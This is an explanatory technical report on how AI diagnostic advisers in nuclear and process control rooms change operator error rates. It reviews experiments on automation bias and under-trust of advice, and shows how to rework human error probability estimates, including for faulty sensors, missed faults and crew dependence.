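Airliners have long had similar functions that use fixed rules instead of AI. A warning computer ranks faults and displays the matching checklist, and collision-avoidance equipment displays an instruction to climb or descend.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a current example, a diagnosis display for a Korean nuclear plant. Cho and Lee designed it for abnormal situations, in which something has failed but the reactor is still running. The crew has to choose the right procedure before the problem worsens and the reactor trips (shuts down automatically).

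When the software detects a problem, a button lights up on the operator's normal screen. Pressing it opens the diagnosis display, where a yellow panel shows the most likely fault and its procedure number. Selecting the panel lists other possible faults, each with a confidence level. A button next to the diagnosis opens the procedure.

The rest of the screen helps the operator judge the diagnosis. One panel shows how much time remains before a trip. A plant diagram uses red, orange and yellow to mark the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. A table shows which of the procedure's entry conditions are true, with a gray entry if a sensor seems faulty. The operator can select any item to see the measurements behind it and how they have changed.

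Cho and Lee give three reasons why an AI diagnosis may be wrong. The fault may be unlike anything in the training data, a broken instrument may give the software false readings, or the real plant may behave differently from the simulator that produced the training data. They have not yet tested the display with operators, but they plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness of the situation, response times and diagnostic accuracy.

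### How the operator's task changes

An operator using this display has several small tasks in place of one large one.

| Task | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice that the button has lit up | The operator is busy with other alarms |
| Interpret the diagnosis | The operator treats a likely fault as a confirmed one |
| Check it against the plant's measurements | The operator skips the check, or looks only at readings that fit |
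| Accept or reject it | The operator accepts a wrong diagnosis or rejects a right one |
| Watch for faults that the software has missed | The operator takes an unlit button as a sign that all is well |

Cho and Lee want operators to compare several possible faults, but the display lists one first and hides the others until the operator asks for them. A hurried operator can go straight from the yellow panel to the procedure. The table of entry conditions offers some protection because it stays on the screen. But because different faults share symptoms, the entry conditions for the wrong procedure could also be met.

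In the Halden experiment, only one of ten crews recognized the stuck gauges in time. Advisory software could have helped the other nine by flagging the faulty sensors, but if it had relied on the same gauges, it would have confirmed the false picture and given the crews a second apparent reason to wait.

Operators with a diagnosis in front of them may also stop looking for other explanations. In an unaided diagnosis, the search itself can turn up a second fault or a reading that doesn't fit. Someone who starts from the software's answer may look only at what the display offers as evidence. (Over months, less unaided diagnosis could also erode the skill itself.)

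### A control-room experiment with good advice

The most detailed recent experiment used a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people equally among four groups and analyzed results from 87 of them. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. They had an hour of training, then an hour of simulated faults.

| Group | Alarms ranked by priority | Procedures | AI adviser |
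|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | Paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The adviser detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a shortened procedure suited to the plant's current state. Groups 3 and 4 differed only in the adviser, so comparing them isolates its effect.

Each participant handled three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, the cooling of the reactor's product failed amid a flood of alarms, and the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

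| Group 4 compared with group 3 | Pressure control | Nitrogen supply | Reactor cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Time to recover the plant | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Severity of the outcome | No significant difference | Less severe | No significant difference |
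| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The adviser clearly made people faster on the two easier faults. This is a safety benefit when time is short, because a faster crew is less likely to run out of it. The evidence on errors is much weaker. With 21 people in each group, a standard test would miss a drop in the failure rate from 50 to 25 percent more than half the time, so the adviser may have prevented errors that the experiment was too small to detect.

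Some of the other reported benefits add little. Group 4 had better "overall performance" on the two easier faults, but Amazu and colleagues defined this by recovery time, so it repeats the recovery-time result. Group 4 was also more accurate on the second fault, but accuracy was measured as the squared distance from the recommended setting, and the researchers entered zero, a perfect score, for six missing values.

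The only significant reduction in errors came from ranking the alarms. In the reactor-cooling scenario, group 2 had a lower error rate than group 1 (*p* = 0.034). This was one of about thirty comparisons between the two groups, so it could be due to chance. Still, a plant considering an AI adviser should probably improve its alarm list first and then see how much the adviser adds.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared two groups, 47 people in all, on the same simulator, one with the AI adviser and one without. Plant outcomes were nearly the same in both groups, but the group with the adviser reacted faster and reported a lower workload. Eye tracking showed this group looked more at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures.

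The paper's abstract reports that situational awareness rose with the adviser, but its results section describes it as lower. Lower awareness would matter most when the adviser failed and the operator had to take over. The two papers do not independently confirm each other, because the same team used the same plant and similar participants in both.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how people erred when an AI advised them. Several did not immediately notice a suggestion from the AI. Some followed the suggestions but skipped crucial steps, and so failed to fix the problem. Many preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time to read the procedures. Others tried to follow both, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

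Designers of an adviser could easily miss the last group's problem. The shortened procedure left out steps that the full one included, so sound advice could look like a contradiction. The researchers don't report how many people made each of these errors or how many opportunities they had to make it, so the observations identify types of error but don't provide an HEP for any of them.

The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when the advice is bad. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal, so following them closely counted as correct.

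There is some evidence of benefits in nuclear tasks too. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision times both fell by 25 percent. The software is old, so the result should not be used to estimate what a current system could do. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. "Consensual operation" and high automation had the two best combined scores. Such a score can help a designer choose between displays, but an analyst can't convert it into an HEP.

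### When the advice is wrong or missing

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to take its silence as reassurance, without enough checking. Researchers in this field borrow Swain's terms "error of omission" and "error of commission" but use them more narrowly. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) explains that people make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no prompt, and an error of commission when they follow wrong guidance despite contrary evidence. Stein writes about people who review safety documents, but both errors are equally possible in a control room.

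The idea comes largely from flight simulator studies in the 1990s. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events it did not announce, and followed its recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

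A year earlier, Mosier and colleagues had studied professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. Some pilots later reported remembering warning signs that had never appeared. A researcher who asks operators why they trusted an adviser may therefore get a sincere but false answer. The HuREX coders relied on video because of the same problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the findings from aviation and monitoring tasks concern automation without AI, but it also describes evidence of automation bias with AI. In one randomized experiment, 2,784 people labeled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favorably. The effect of effort is relevant to any display on which operators can accept a diagnosis with one press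 but need several to investigate it.

The largest recent experiment close to safety-critical monitoring comes from medicine. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were about to need emergency care and low ratings to the rest.

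All participants saw the patients' vital signs and test results. Depending on the condition, they also saw the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither. The predictions ranged from accurate to badly wrong, so the researchers could see how people coped with advice of varying quality.

Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. A share of correct decisions can't fall by more than 100 percent, so these figures describe a score based on the ratings, not changes in a human error probability. They still show that the same tool can greatly improve or worsen performance, depending on the case.

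If both percentages are measured against performance without AI, an AI whose wrong predictions were all as damaging as the worst ones would need to be right about 65 percent of the time to do more good than harm on average. Many systems would easily exceed that. A plant could still have a serious problem, because one wrong diagnosis in a rare accident may matter more than a hundred right ones in minor faults.

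The annotations made little difference, even when they pointed away from a wrong prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and participants followed it. Displays like Cho and Lee's may have the same problem, because they depend on operators weighing the reasons for a diagnosis. The evidence is limited, though, because nearly all the participants were students giving ratings in a course exercise, not treating patients they were responsible for.

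Other medical studies give smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26 percent. If this is a relative increase, an error probability of 0.10 would become 0.126. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task and the display, so there is no general multiplier for bad advice to apply to an HEP. *Stuck on Suggestions* also finds the evidence on time pressure ambiguous, so an analyst can't assume that the usual time-pressure multiplier applies to the decision to trust an adviser.

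Many experiments measure how often people adopt an AI's wrong answer, but not how often they miss something the AI never mentioned. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task, and reports that participants switched to the AI's wrong answer at rates of 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. Participants always had an item to identify, so the experiment could not show how often people miss what the AI leaves out. That may be the more dangerous error in a control room, because there is no wrong statement on the screen for anyone to question.

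### Does expertise protect operators?

Experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, while all four that did not find it tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. Expertise and motivation usually go together in these studies, so it is hard to tell which one protects people.

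Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used a skin-diagnosis AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. The influence of wrong advice fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. Stein cites another medical study in which hospital residents' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 percent when they used a tool that researchers had manipulated.

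The closest nuclear evidence is the comparison of automatic and manual control on the Rancor simulator. Students were 4.1 times as likely to make errors on the automated tasks as on the manual ones. The ratio for licensed operators was 1.7, which was not statistically significant. When Park and colleagues combined the two groups, the ratio was about 2.7.

The data are compatible with both no effect in operators and a substantial one, so they do not show that expertise removes the effect. Operators were still estimated to make more errors with automation, and a larger sample might confirm this.

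Park and colleagues also call these figures regression coefficients but interpret them as ratios. In a logistic regression, a common model for errors, a coefficient of 2.7 would multiply the odds of an error by about 15. The number is more plausible as a ratio, but anyone who wants to use it should first recalculate it from the counts of errors and opportunities for error.

Rancor's automation also differed from an AI adviser because it carried out the control actions itself and never offered a diagnosis. The result suggests that people can neglect monitoring when automation is controlling the system, but it provides little evidence of how often an operator would accept a wrong diagnosis.

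### Rejecting advice that is right

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that people more often trusted AI advice too little than too much, although warnings about automation bias focus on too much trust. The paper analyzed over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again, but none of the datasets came from a control room or a cockpit.

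The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, assuming that each case has two possible answers and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Errors after the advice |
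|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 210 | 139 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 130 | 26 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 100 |

People would make 310 errors without advice and make about 265 with it. More than five times as many of the remaining errors come from rejecting correct advice as from following wrong advice. An operator who accepted all the advice would make 230 errors, fewer than one who judged each case.

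These results depend on how accurate the AI is. Some of the datasets date from 2019, so 77 percent is not the accuracy of current systems. As the AI improves, rejecting its advice leads to more errors. The results also count every error equally. An operator who ignores a correct diagnosis may lose ten minutes before finding the fault unaided, while an operator who follows a wrong one may shut off a pump that the plant needs. In a plant where following wrong advice is much worse than ignoring correct advice, some suspicion is justified even if it leads operators to reject some correct advice.

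Telling operators to trust the AI more, or less, is unlikely to solve the problem. People in these datasets accepted 34 percent of the right advice that contradicted them and 20 percent of the wrong advice, so they were poor at telling one from the other. Changing how much they trust the AI would raise or lower both percentages together. To accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong, operators need some way to recognize a bad diagnosis, such as a reading that the AI did not use.

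Explanations don't reliably provide this. Four of the datasets included AI advice with explanations, and expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone.

Experience with the system may not teach operators to recognize its mistakes either. Stein argues that an aid that is right 95 percent of the time causes its most serious failures after people have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The 165 Korean sessions contained only 12 fault diagnoses. An adviser with that accuracy would have made an average of 0.6 errors across those 12, so most crews would have finished training without seeing it fail.

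### One diagnosis for the whole crew

Control room operators rely on each other to catch errors. Suppose an operator accepts a wrong AI diagnosis 20 percent of the time, as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, and the rest of the crew misses the mistake 44 percent of the time, the share of information errors that went uncorrected in the Korean digital control rooms. If the two failures are independent, the mistake goes uncorrected in about 9 percent (0.20 × 0.44) of the cases in which the AI is wrong.

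The failures are unlikely to be independent if everyone is looking at the same yellow panel. Under THERP's rule for high dependence, colleagues would miss the mistake 72 percent of the time, and it would get through in about 14 percent of cases. If the colleagues read the same panel and agreed, it would get through in the full 20 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for a control-room crew with an AI adviser, but they show how much of the crew's protection could disappear even if each operator were no more gullible than before.

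In *A Deliberate Cognitive Friction Framework for AI Overreliance Mitigation in Nuclear MCRs*, Kang writes that operators who uncritically accept AI advice in a main control room could make a wrong diagnosis, follow the wrong procedure and miss safety actions. Each error would lead to the next, so one wrong diagnosis could cause the failure of several actions that a risk model treats as separate. Kang proposes to make acceptance less automatic, mainly by controlling when the AI's conclusion appears. Stein similarly recommends that reviewers form a view before they see the AI's output.

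Berger and colleagues tested a version of this idea by recombining existing decisions. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. This procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving people the advice directly. The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

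However, the method was worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person supported the right answer only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who saw the advice themselves kept their right answer 80 percent of the time. Cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead the second person, although neither had seen the other's answer. In a control room, a faulty gauge could likewise mislead both the AI and an operator who had not seen its diagnosis.

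A separate diagnosis also takes time. In the Korean feed-and-bleed estimate, the crew had only 20 minutes to act once the water level had fallen far enough. Waiting for a second opinion would use some of the minutes the adviser had saved. For a slow fault with hours to spare, the delay would matter little, and the second operator could use the time to check instruments the software doesn't read.

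## Deciding whether an existing estimate can be reused

Kim and colleagues say that an analyst may apply the HuREX data to an event only if the operators involved have the same procedures and interface as the crews in the recorded sessions. Otherwise, the analyst has to work out how the difference affects reliability and adjust the HEP. An AI adviser changes the interface and sometimes the procedures, so a plant that installs one can't assume its old HEPs still hold.

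SACADA analysts assume, more loosely, that different tasks have similar HEPs if their contexts match. Two trials can match on workload, time pressure and every other recorded factor even though advisory software had already suggested a diagnosis in one of them. A search of the database will pool these trials unless someone has recorded the software as part of the context.

British regulators ran a pilot project on AI in 2023. One of its recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, was to assume that an AI system's training data are no longer adequate when the system moves to a new operation. The same assumption is a sensible starting point for data about people, so an old HEP should count as out of date until a comparison shows that it still applies.

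### Comparing the task before and after

An adviser usually changes only some of the tasks in an event, so the analyst has to make the comparison separately for each task. The analyst can work down this table in order.

| Compare | How an adviser could change it | What to do if it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task steps | The operator reviews a diagnosis instead of making one | Drop the old HEP and estimate the new steps |
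| 2. Information | The software filters alarms or lists one fault first | Re-estimate every task that uses this information |
| 3. Time | An early warning adds minutes, but checking the advice uses some of them | Recalculate the chance of running out of time |
| 4. Checks | A colleague sees the same advice before checking the operator's work | Replace the recovery failure probability |
| 5. Training | Operators rarely practice the task unaided | Use data from operators with similar recent practice |
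| 6. Effect of a wrong cue | A faulty sensor now produces bad advice as well as a bad reading | Estimate the faulty-sensor case separately |

The question about steps comes first because a task with different steps needs a new estimate regardless of the other answers. The effect of a wrong cue is the easiest to miss because nothing looks different while the sensors work.

The analyst should make this comparison by walking through the procedure with operators. *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) describes what can happen when analysts do not. In the harder tube rupture scenario at Halden, a steam line break and failed sensors hid the radiation that normally reveals the leak. One team of analysts judged the procedures adequate because they were standard in the industry. Every team that did not examine the specific procedure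 steps got the HEP wrong, because it did not see how the missing radiation signal would delay the crew. In the later US study, some analysts only asked instructors and senior operators for their opinion of a time-critical action. The analysts who walked through the action with them found that there was not enough time to complete it.

After the comparison, each task falls into one of three groups.

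| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Reusable | Opening a relief valve with the same control, once the crew has decided to open it |
| Reusable with an adjustment | Opening the same valve when the colleague who used to check it is now busy with the adviser |
| Not reusable | Diagnosing a fault that the software now diagnoses first |

The adjustment can be simple if only one part of the estimate has changed. Suppose operators initially get the valve wrong 4 times in 1,000 and a colleague misses half of these errors, so the HEP is 0.002. If the colleague no longer checks, the initial error probability still holds but the HEP rises to 0.004. The analyst needs some evidence of how large the change is to make this kind of adjustment. Without any, the analyst should not reuse the estimate.

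James Chang's feed-and-bleed estimate might be only partly reusable if the plant adds software that detects the loss of cooling and recommends feed and bleed. The HEP of 0.0024 for stopping the pumps, starting the injection and opening the valves, about 13 percent of the total, still applies if the controls and the available time are the same. The 0.0034 for deciding does not apply, because the crew now has a recommendation when it decides. The 0.0129 for noticing the red branch is also doubtful, since the crew may rely on the software's alert and watch the old display less.

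Somewhat more of the Korean estimate would still apply. Switching on power at a cabinet outside the control room contributed 0.0179 of its 0.0779 before the final recovery factor, and an adviser that only diagnoses faults would not affect that step. If an adviser recommends an action that no procedure describes, analysts following the HuREX rules give crews no credit for it unless the analysts can show that training has made operators skilled at it.

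Analysts also have to repeat the comparison when the software changes. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), mostly assumes systems that stop learning before a plant installs them. If a system kept learning in service, somebody would have to show that every possible change in its behavior was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Changes to an AI adviser can also make an HEP estimated with an earlier version wrong. For example, an update that makes the advice wrong less often, but more convincing when it is wrong, could raise or lower the HEP.

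### Combining right and wrong advice

For a task that the adviser changes, the analyst needs two new error probabilities, one for occasions when the advice is right and one for occasions when it is wrong:

aided error = P(advice right) × error given right advice + P(advice wrong) × error given wrong advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided operators misdiagnose a fault with probability 0.02. With right advice the probability is 0.004, and with wrong advice it is 0.4. If the advice is wrong 1.5 percent of the time, the aided error is

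0.985 × 0.004 + 0.015 × 0.4 = 0.0039 + 0.0060 ≈ 0.01

The adviser therefore halves the HEP. Wrong advice is rare but accounts for 60 percent of the remaining errors.

The adviser stops being useful when the aided error equals the unaided error. This happens when the share of wrong advice is

(unaided error − error given right advice) / (error given wrong advice − error given right advice)

Here the break-even point is 0.016/0.396, or about 4 percent. It is lower for tasks that crews already do well. If the unaided HEP were 0.0034, as in Chang's estimate for deciding, and right advice again cut errors by four fifths, the adviser would do harm on average if it were wrong more than about 0.7 percent of the time.

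*PSA Integration*, a page on a research website about AI in nuclear operations, presents the same idea as an event tree with four branches. The advice is right or wrong, and the operator follows or overrides it. The page treats following right advice and overriding wrong advice as successes. But an operator who follows right advice can still press the wrong button, and one who rejects wrong advice can choose another wrong response. If 35 percent of operators accept a wrong diagnosis and 8 percent of the others pick a different wrong one, the error probability given wrong advice is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.08, or about 0.40. Counting only the operators who followed the advice would give 0.35.

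According to *PSA Integration*, the two largest sources of uncertainty are how often the AI is right and how readily operators follow it without checking. They are also the two largest in the invented example.

| Change to the example | Aided error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0099 |
| Errors given right advice are twice as likely (0.008) | 0.0139 |
| Wrong advice is twice as common (3 percent) | 0.0159 |
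| Errors given wrong advice are twice as likely (0.8) | 0.0159 |
| Advice is wrong 5 percent of the time, with an error probability of 0.8 | 0.0438 |

Since nobody has good data for these inputs yet, *PSA Integration* recommends entering pessimistic values and checking whether the adviser still helps. The last row does this, and the adviser fails the test, with more than twice the unaided error. Although passing would be strong evidence for the adviser, failing means only that the plant needs measurements before it can claim a benefit.

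The share of wrong advice also has to apply to the accident being assessed. A developer may report an accuracy of 98.5 percent across a large set of simulated faults, most of them ordinary. The accidents that matter in a risk assessment often combine several failures, and the software may have been trained on few examples like them. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden research program notes that developers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 percent of the time, whereas nuclear process control deals in failure rates around one in a million. An adviser that was wrong 6 percent of the time would raise the error in the invented example to 0.028, so 94 percent would be too low. But one in a million is stricter than necessary if the crew can reject the advice. The adviser's accuracy needs to beat the break-even point in the accidents that contribute most to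 the risk.

### When the adviser gives no advice

The adviser may also give no advice. If it is switched off and the operators know that, they have to do the task themselves, so the old unaided HEP is a reasonable starting point. The analyst may need to raise that HEP if the operators' skills have faded.

If the software is running but has missed the fault, operators may find its silence reassuring, although Stein points out that silence can simply reflect the limits of what the software can detect or gaps in its training data. Their error probability could then be well above the unaided value.

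The formula needs a separate term for cases where the adviser gives no advice. In this version of the example, the adviser misses 8 percent of faults, and operators who see no advice fail to diagnose the fault 10 percent of the time.

| Advice | Share of occasions | Error probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.905 | 0.004 | 0.0036 |
| Wrong | 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.0060 |
| None, though a fault exists | 0.080 | 0.1 | 0.0080 |
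| Total | 1 | | 0.0176 |

Most of the adviser's benefit is lost, even though it gives wrong advice no more often than before. If the error probability when the adviser is silent rose above about 0.13, operators would do worse with the adviser than without it. An analyst who used the unaided probability of 0.02 for silent occasions would calculate a total of 0.011 and miss the lost benefit.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, because it covers only occasions when there is a fault to diagnose. An adviser that reports a fault in a healthy plant could prompt a crew to shut down equipment unnecessarily. Risk analysts model an operator action that starts an accident separately from a failure to respond to one. Bye and colleagues say that digital systems create new opportunities for such actions, and that methods for finding and handling them are underexplored.

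### One fault that misleads both

The aided error probability of 0.01 is an average over all occasions, but a risk assessment has to deal with particular accidents. The average does not apply to an accident in which a faulty sensor makes the advice wrong every time. The error probability is then 0.4, about 40 times the average.

Even 0.4 may be too low for an accident in which a sensor has failed. When a software flaw makes the advice wrong but the instruments are correct, an operator who checks them can discover the mistake. If a sensor has failed, the reading the operator uses to check the advice may be wrong in the same way. Suppose that 60 percent of wrong advice comes from software flaws, with an error probability of 0.2, and 40 percent from faulty sensors, with an error probability of 0.7. The average error probability is still 0.4, but the probability for the accident with the faulty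 sensor is 0.7.

A cyberattack could have the same effect as a failed sensor. Bye and colleagues warn that it could falsify the indicators that operators need, and false indicators could also cause errors in the software's output.

The adviser is wrong with probability 0.015, and the operator errs with probability 0.4 after wrong advice, so the probability that both are wrong is 0.015 × 0.4 = 0.006. Using the unaided operator's error probability of 0.02 instead would treat the two as independent and give 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.0003. That is 20 times too low, because 0.02 applies to someone who hasn't just received wrong advice. *PSA Integration* places the relationship between adviser and operator somewhere between independence and complete dependence, because they share plant data but the operator can still use other knowledge to overrule the software.

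The mistake is larger if the sensor behind the AI's advice also controls a safety system. Suppose one faulty gauge causes all the wrong advice in the example. An automatic backup normally protects the plant from 99 percent of crew errors, but it uses the same gauge and never starts when the gauge is faulty.

| Gauge | Share of accidents | Crew error | Backup fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
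| Working | 0.985 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Faulty | 0.015 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.00600 |
| Total | | | | 0.00604 |

The event tree should branch on the state of the sensor first and then use a separate HEP on each branch. Multiplying the averages instead, 0.0099 for the crew and 0.025 for the backup, gives a failure probability of 0.00025. The correct figure is about 24 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the faulty gauge.

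In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, faulty sensor data triggered both automatic nose-down commands and contradictory cockpit warnings. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarizes an argument that pilots had never learned to understand or override what they faced. Because that automation acted by itself, the accidents provide little evidence about how often people accept advice. But they show that an analyst has to trace a sensor through every system that uses it. Contradictory warnings at least alert a crew that something is inconsistent, whereas a gauge and an adviser that are wrong in the same way would not.

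### Whether AI needs new methods

Specialists disagree about whether existing HRA methods can handle any of this. Bye thinks that most modern methods can, because they start from what a person has to do. Digital systems and automation did create failure modes that analysts have to include. Bye says "maybe not" when considering whether AI will add any beyond those of ordinary automation, since the operator's role matters rather than how engineers built the technology. An operator can trust a wrong diagnosis from a neural network for much the same reasons as one from fixed rules.

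Earlier work on digital control rooms supports this view. Bye and colleagues report that the error categories in some older methods needed a few additions to cover computerized procedures and more automation. The categories in IDHEAS-ECA describe mental functions, such as detection and understanding, so they apply to any control room. Xing and Chang call IDHEAS-ECA technology-neutral and say it should apply to digital systems "in principle".

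Their demonstration, though, is limited to two cases adapted from real events, both about people maintaining or operating digital equipment rather than controlling a reactor. They lacked the context to assess many of the performance influencing factors, and they describe validation as ongoing.

*Report 5*, a summary on the same research website as *PSA Integration*, reaches the opposite conclusion after applying three methods to AI-assisted scenarios. All three, it concludes, need extending:

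- SPAR-H can take extra multipliers for the AI's reliability and the operator's trust. But its rules for dependence can't represent a chain in which an earlier action affects the advice and both affect the operator's response.
- ATHEANA, an NRC method that searches for situations likely to push operators into error, would need to include those in which advice makes the wrong action look right.
- IDHEAS-ECA is the easiest to extend, because it separates the ways a mental function can fail from the conditions that make failure more likely.

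The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. *Report 5* places automation bias under failures of decisionmaking, fatigue from too many alerts under detection, and confusion about what the software is doing under understanding. These categories already exist, as Bye would predict. The report puts failures to reconcile the operator's view with the AI's under "teamwork". The closest function in IDHEAS-ECA is interteam coordination, which Xing and Chang define as work between separate groups, so an extension is probably necessary here.

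Some of the proposed additions would also count the AI's reliability twice. *Report 5* suggests new factors for the AI's reliability and for whether its recommendation is correct, as well as new event tree branches for correct and incorrect advice. The probabilities of those branches would already account for the AI's reliability. A multiplier for unreliable AI would then be justified only for a separate effect, such as operators ignoring good advice because the software has a poor record.

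*Human Reliability Analysis*, another page from the website, lists three new human failure events: following wrong AI advice, overriding right advice, and failing to detect a hallucination. A hallucination is invented information that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, presents as fact. An operator who acts on one is usually following wrong advice, so an analyst should not add both events to the total. Hallucination still matters as a cause, because a chatbot can back up a wrong diagnosis with an invented reading or procedure step. A warning computer with fixed rules can't do that, which is perhaps the best reason to doubt that AI behaves just like older automation.

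Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface deficiencies in 42.6 percent of the events, and the odds that operators had departed from the procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the rest. They argue that HRA should add a combined factor for mismatches between the procedure and the screen, because treating the two separately misses how one makes the other worse.

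An AI adviser could create this kind of mismatch, as it did for the participants in the formaldehyde experiment who thought the advice and the procedure conflicted. But the odds ratio of 2.35 can't be used to multiply an HEP. Like other incident reports, these leave out the occasions when operators coped with a poor screen. An odds ratio also differs from a ratio of probabilities. If 30 percent of the events without interface problems involved a departure from the procedure, an odds ratio of 2.35 would mean that 50 percent of the events with them did, which is 1.7 times the share.

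Separating the method from the numbers resolves much of the dispute. A method is a way of listing tasks, finding how each could fail and combining the results. An analyst can use IDHEAS-ECA to describe an operator who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis, for example by recording the advice as unreliable information and the result as a failure of understanding. But the probability the analyst then looks up comes mostly from data on people who had no AI adviser. Bye's argument is a good reason to keep using the method, but not to keep using that probability.

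The critics are right that the numerical evidence is missing. *Human Reliability Analysis* states that nobody has measured error rates for operators advised by large language models in nuclear settings, and *Report 5* describes all its values as illustrative as of April 2026. The rules for dependence need more work than any other part of the methods, because older rules link one human error to another and do not account for a machine that influences both the operator and the person who checks the operator's work.

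### Estimating errors while the crew works

A more ambitious proposal is to calculate the HEP during the event and use it to control the adviser. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, describe such a system for a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. It works in several steps:

1. A neural network diagnoses the fault from the plant's measurements.
2. Software finds the matching procedure and links each step to the buttons and screens that the operator needs.
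3. A computer model of human attention and memory simulates an operator doing these steps and predicts how long they will take. From this, the system calculates the chance of running out of time.
4. A large language model rates the performance influencing factors and calculates an HEP using IDHEAS-ECA.
5. A "safety gate" combines the two probabilities. If the risk is low, the system may help the operator move between screens. If it is high, the system may only make suggestions, with an explanation of the risk, and the operator has to approve any action.

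Xiao and colleagues tried the system with graduate students carrying out shutdown procedures on a simulator. The paper first gives the number of students as three and later as six. Six is more likely, because each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on the simulator and the total was about three hours. The predicted times agreed closely with recordings of the students' cursors, and the predicted workload agreed with their questionnaires. The paper reports no comparison of errors with and without the gate, so it doesn't show that the gate prevents errors. The students also marked off each step on a paper card, which eliminated omissions, so there were none for the system to predict.

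The HEP calculation takes up to 150 seconds, an eighth of the 20 minutes that the Korean crew had for feed and bleed. The plant may have changed by the time the result appears. The system also assumes that response times vary fairly little, with 90 percent of crews taking between about 0.6 and 1.6 times the typical time. For a crew that typically needs 5 minutes and has 20, this gives about a 4 in 10 million chance of running out of time. Hunter and colleagues assumed wider spreads and got between 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 100 for the same times.

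A live estimate also has the same problems as the old numbers. IDHEAS-ECA's probabilities describe people without this adviser, so the gate would control the advice using an HEP that leaves out the advice's effect. If a faulty sensor leads the neural network to the wrong diagnosis, the system will choose the wrong procedure and calculate the HEP for the wrong task. It could then report a low HEP when the crew most needs a warning.

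The gate's response to high risk is also questionable. It requires human approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, but an overloaded operator is poorly placed to check a recommendation and may simply approve it.

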